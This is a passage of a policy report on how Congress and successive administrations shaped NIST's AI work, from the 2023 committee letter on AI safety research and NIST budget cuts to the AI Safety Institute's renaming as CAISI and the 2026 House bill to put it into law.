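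Lofgren, like Lucas, thought Congress should decide how to regulate AI. She was willing to let the president act first, and she expected the eventual rules to go beyond voluntary guidance. The word "demonstrable" suggests she would have wanted evidence of a harm before regulating it. Six weeks later, she signed a letter that asked NIST for better evidence.

### The letter on AI safety research

The letter, dated December 14, 2023, went to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Lucas and Lofgren signed it with the leaders of two subcommittees: Obernolte and Mike Collins of Georgia for the Republicans, and Haley Stevens of Michigan and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina for the Democrats. They objected to the state of AI safety research and to how NIST planned to fund it.

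Committee members wrote that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by experts, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). Researchers disagreed about what the field covered and how to define its terms. Developing new sets of tests that would work for several generations of language models "could itself take years", even before anyone considered how people were using the models. The members complained that outside groups "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims", according to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

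The letter's footnotes cite a report by the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, on the biosecurity risks of advanced AI models. The members used it as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. The lack of review is a reason for caution about the report's findings, but it is weak support for the rest of the charge, that researchers across the field keep their evidence secret or mostly cite each other. RAND had published the report, so outside experts could read and criticize it, and one report cannot show how a whole field behaves. It was also odd for this committee to emphasize journal review, since Lucas admired the AI RMF for the public consultation behind it.

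The members' points about definitions and tests were better supported. Lucas had found two federal documents with conflicting scopes. Eleven months after the letter, the American and British institutes could still offer only preliminary findings from their first test of an unreleased model.

The complaint about funding concerned AI safety research grants that NIST intended to give to two outside groups. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for Lucas, said NIST staff had told committee staff about the plan on November 2, three days after Biden signed the order. There had been no apparent competition or public notice. Committee staff grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on the AISI on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. The members asked for another briefing and told NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards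 as other federally funded researchers.

The letter did not name the two groups. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told the reporter that one was RAND. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny this, Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, and RAND did not answer questions about it. If one group was RAND, there was good reason to want an open competition, because senior RAND staff had advised extensively on the order. RAND had also received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

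The policy specialist said that people who study such risks have "no benchmarks", and that this troubled a committee devoted to measurement. But an employee of a large AI company has an interest in how the government tests AI, and the committee had sought RAND's views before. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), it had invited RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to testify about AI that June. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who also testified that day, later welcomed the December letter as a sign that Congress was learning "how much measurement matters".

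NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". Its spokesperson would not say whether staff had discussed RAND on November 2. Both accounts could be true, because NIST could have intended to choose RAND without having formally decided to. On December 19, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models, according to AIPressRoom. The request may have been unrelated to the letter, since the order had already assigned NIST to write guidelines on the subject.

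The members also wrote, incorrectly, that the order had directed NIST to create the AISI, and Foushee's press release repeated the mistake by saying the order had established it. Locascio testified to the committee the following May that Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo had announced the institute after the order.

The signers still supported the institute. On February 22, 2024, Stevens and Obernolte asked House appropriators for an extra $10 million to set it up, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Lofgren joined them, along with another Democrat and two more Republicans. Obernolte's request fits with his objection to the DPA four months later, because the institute worked with companies that chose to cooperate, while the reporting duty was compulsory.

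### Deadlines and money

By the committee's hearing on May 22, 2024, NIST was two months from its main deadline and had less money than the year before. Lucas (2024), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, called NIST "mighty" but small, with resources "spread exceptionally thin". He feared that the order's assignments would distract from NIST's core programs and that the short deadlines would lead to poor work. He repeated a line from the December letter, saying the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right".

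Lofgren (2024) made the budget cut, which Lucas did not mention, her main subject in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities*. She said NIST had suffered a "devastating 10 percent cut" in fiscal 2024, had already let students and postdoctoral researchers go, and faced another cut. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that Locascio confirmed NIST had frozen hiring and pared back some programs.

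In written answers to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, NIST said the cut to its research account was $33 million, not counting outside projects Congress had told it to fund. That is between 3 and 4 percent of the $975 million NIST wanted for the account in 2025, so Lofgren's 10 percent probably refers to the agency's whole budget, including money for buildings. NIST planned to take $12.3 million of the $33 million from grants and similar awards. A forensic science center led by Iowa State University lost the tenth and last year of its funding, worth $3.8 million.

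Lofgren's main example was the National Vulnerability Database, which governments and companies use to find and fix security flaws in software. NIST had scaled back its processing of these flaws in February, leaving a backlog of more than 6,000, and Lofgren blamed budget cuts "driven by the majority party". But the 2024 cut cannot have caused the slowdown by itself, because Congress was still working on that year's appropriation in late February. In a written question, Lofgren also blamed the temporary funding bills that Congress had passed in the meantime. NIST later found up to $8.5 million a year for the database by reducing its work on federal identity cards, limiting university grants and sending fewer people to meetings on technical standards.

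These answers mostly support Lofgren's explanation. NIST attributed the forensic center's loss "solely" to the budget and did not blame the order for any of the cutbacks. But the answers also give Lucas's fear some support. When NIST looked for savings, it protected subjects that Congress had told it to prioritize, including critical and emerging technologies such as AI, so other programs had to absorb more of the cut. That priority came from Congress's spending instructions, so NIST might have protected AI even if Biden had never signed the order.

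As for rushing, NIST released its main red-teaming guidance in July only as a draft, which was roughly the choice Lucas had asked for.

For fiscal 2025, the administration requested $50 million to carry out the order and build up the AISI. Lucas asked NIST to justify this "price tag" for the institute. NIST answered that $40.1 million was for the institute, mainly to turn its pilot tests of unreleased models into a reliable program. The other $9.9 million was for AI work in NIST's laboratories. The request was an increase of $41.7 million, which implies that NIST had about $8.3 million for this work at the time. The increase was larger than the cut to the research account in 2024.

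The request was also little more than half of the $93.7 million that the committee's 2020 act had authorized for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025. But the committee could not provide the money, and Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee were proposing to cut NIST's budget by a further 6 percent. When Lofgren asked whether that would mean losing staff, Locascio said, "Yes, we will have to consider that," according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

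## The 2025 revocation and the effort to put the institute into law

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and lists the AI order 59th. Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but gives no reason for canceling anything on AI. The order also directs two White House officials to review what agencies had done under all 78 and to "rescind, replace, or amend" those actions as appropriate.

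Three days later, Trump signed an order devoted to AI, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to review actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that were inconsistent with, or an obstacle to, a policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to write an AI action plan.

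The January 20 order cancelled Biden's instructions, and the January 23 order dealt with what agencies had already produced under them. Neither order names NIST or withdraws any of its documents.

### What ended and what survived

The revocation most weakened the duty to report training plans and safety tests. Commerce was no longer instructed to demand reports from developers, and its regulation was still only a proposal, so it bound nobody. But Commerce still held delegated authority under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so it could send AI companies another compulsory survey without a new executive order. Trump's two orders both leave intact the authority that the law gives to agencies. He made a similar point in March 2025, when he reported to Congress that a national emergency over cyberattacks was still in effect. That emergency had been declared in a 2015 order that Biden's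 order had amended.

After the revocation, NIST no longer had to complete its unfinished assignments, including the final versions of its guidance on misuse (AI 800-1) and its guidelines on differential privacy. Commerce no longer had to send the president a report on global standards. But the 2020 act that directs NIST to support standards and advance guidelines was still law, so NIST could choose which work to finish. It published the final privacy guidelines in March 2025. AI 800-1 seems to have stayed at its second draft, which was open for comment when Trump revoked the order.

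The Generative AI Profile and the guide to secure software could stay in use after the order was revoked on January 20, because both had always been voluntary. The revocation had more effect on the ways NIST's advice might have become compulsory. Regulators of power companies and hospitals no longer had a presidential instruction to take steps toward mandating parts of the AI RMF. The January 23 order gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The office replaced both in April 2025 but kept a set of minimum risk practices for "high-impact" uses, so part of Executive Order 14110's firmest requirement survived the revocation.

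The AI RMF itself was safer because Congress had required NIST to produce it. A president cannot repeal that requirement, but he can tell NIST to rewrite the framework.

The AI Safety Institute also outlasted the order, but no statute protected it, so the next Commerce secretary could rename it, redirect it or shut it down without approval from Congress.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute's first months under Trump were uncertain. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who were new to their jobs. The plan particularly threatened the institute because it had hired most of its staff in the previous year. NIST seems to have dismissed far fewer people in March.

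In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. That was a strange charge, because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone and had tested models only when companies agreed.

Much of the institute's work carried over to CAISI. In November 2024 the institute had set up a taskforce to test AI for national security risks, with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. The taskforce kept growing under CAISI, according to an updated version of NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI also kept the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according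 to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The center's outlook changed most. NIST says the center's mission now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for CAISI to work with developers to test the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI was also to examine Chinese models for security flaws and for agreement with Communist Party positions. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that some AI safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations.

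The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from the AI RMF. It did not mention the Generative AI Profile, which NIST appears to have left in place. But the profile is a companion to the framework, and at least three of the profile's 12 risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover the same subjects. A revision of the framework that followed the plan closely would be hard to reconcile with the current profile.

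Six months after the plan came out, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, defended these changes before a House Science subcommittee. Members of both parties questioned him about the administration's plans for NIST and CAISI, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Jay Obernolte, who in 2024 had attacked Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, asked whether CAISI had enough resources. FedScoop (2026) reported Kratsios's answer that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

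Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, about a quarter of the $40.1 million that NIST had wanted for the institute in 2025.

CAISI nevertheless widened its access to unreleased models. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI now had agreements with five companies. But its leadership was unstable. Chris Fall, who had become director in April, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counted this as the center's second change of leadership in three months.

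### Who sees new models first

By then, the White House had given the leading role in a new testing program to other agencies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and on June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to do two things:

- develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"
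- design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners

The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead this work. NIST is one of several bodies they must consult. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered.

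A developer could calculate for itself whether a model met Biden's computing threshold, but Trump's threshold depends on classified tests, so a developer may have to ask the government whether a model qualifies. The framework lets developers ask while a model is still under development.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some of the tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked, but described a shift in emphasis from making AI systems safe to protecting them and other systems from attack. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired an Oversight subcommittee, had raised the same objection to Biden's reporting requirement two years earlier.

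Trump's order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this does not stop the government from using other powers. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration did not approve a broad launch until early July.

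Adam Conner described this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argued that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, and Conner conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the episode comes much closer than anything in Biden's order to the "permission based approval process" that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, feared in 2023.

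*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described CAISI as "sidelined" and only peripherally involved in the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, even though its parent department, Commerce, had formally imposed the controls. According to the article, CAISI has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence.

CAISI may also have lost some freedom to publish. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised reports that CAISI had orders to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. Any such orders may not have covered Chinese models, since NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16.

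Even less is public about the new framework. An official said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not release it. In early November, the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what role, if any, CAISI has in the testing.

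### The committee's bills

The House Science Committee had tried to give the institute a basis in law before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 it approved nine AI bills, including one to authorize a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST. The center would have done much of the institute's work, though its name omitted "safety". The House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The institute still had no basis in law when Trump revoked Biden's order 17 days later.

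Since then, the committee's leaders have tried to make the institute permanent. MeriTalk traced Obernolte's plan to write CAISI into law to the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force on AI that he had led. He introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin of Texas, who had succeeded Lucas as chairman. The bill amends the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required the AI RMF. It also renames the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym CAISI.

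The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later, on June 25. The two parties' leaders praised it for different reasons. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin linked it to Trump's Action Plan and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) called it "critical legislation" and put measuring the risks of advanced AI first among the center's tasks.

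Funding was harder to settle. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, a total of $120 million. The annual amount is at least double what Congress provided for 2026, but only half of what NIST had requested for the institute two years earlier, when the institute had fewer companies to work with. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him conceding that nobody could yet know "exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

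Babin had said the right figure might be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he worried that the wrong number could "undermine future progress on the bill". He did not say who might object. Even with $100 million authorized, the center would have had to wait for appropriators to provide the money.

The committee was less cautious about adding work. House Science Committee Republicans list three amendments that gave the center more to do, all of them offered by Democrats and adopted by voice vote:

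- Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents.
- Foushee added research on explaining how models reach their answers.
- George Whitesides of California added a task of tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own.

Foushee withdrew another, on assessing risks to children.

Of the ten AI bills the committee approved that day, seven assigned work to NIST. Some of that work covers subjects from Biden's order. One bill directs NIST to support standards for identifying AI-generated content, work that NIST's 2024 report on synthetic content had begun. Another would set up a database of AI flaws, which Lofgren compared to the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST had fallen behind in 2024. That year, Lucas complained that the White House was spreading NIST too thin. The committee's own bills now carry the same risk.

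The agreement between the parties had limits. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend the data center bill to have NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She did not offer the amendment because, she said, the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she did.

Obernolte is pursuing the same goal through a much larger package, a 269-page discussion draft that he released with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on June 4, 2026. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) covers CAISI in section 102 and combines it with safety rules for the most advanced models. The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, which makes it far more contentious than H.R. 9363. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes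 three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). In July, House members introduced the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

Separating the center from the fight over state laws probably helped H.R. 9363 win every vote in committee, but it did not bring a quick vote in the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by September 17. Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9363 before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse as the 2024 bill did, and the next Commerce secretary will be as free to remake the center as Lutnick was.
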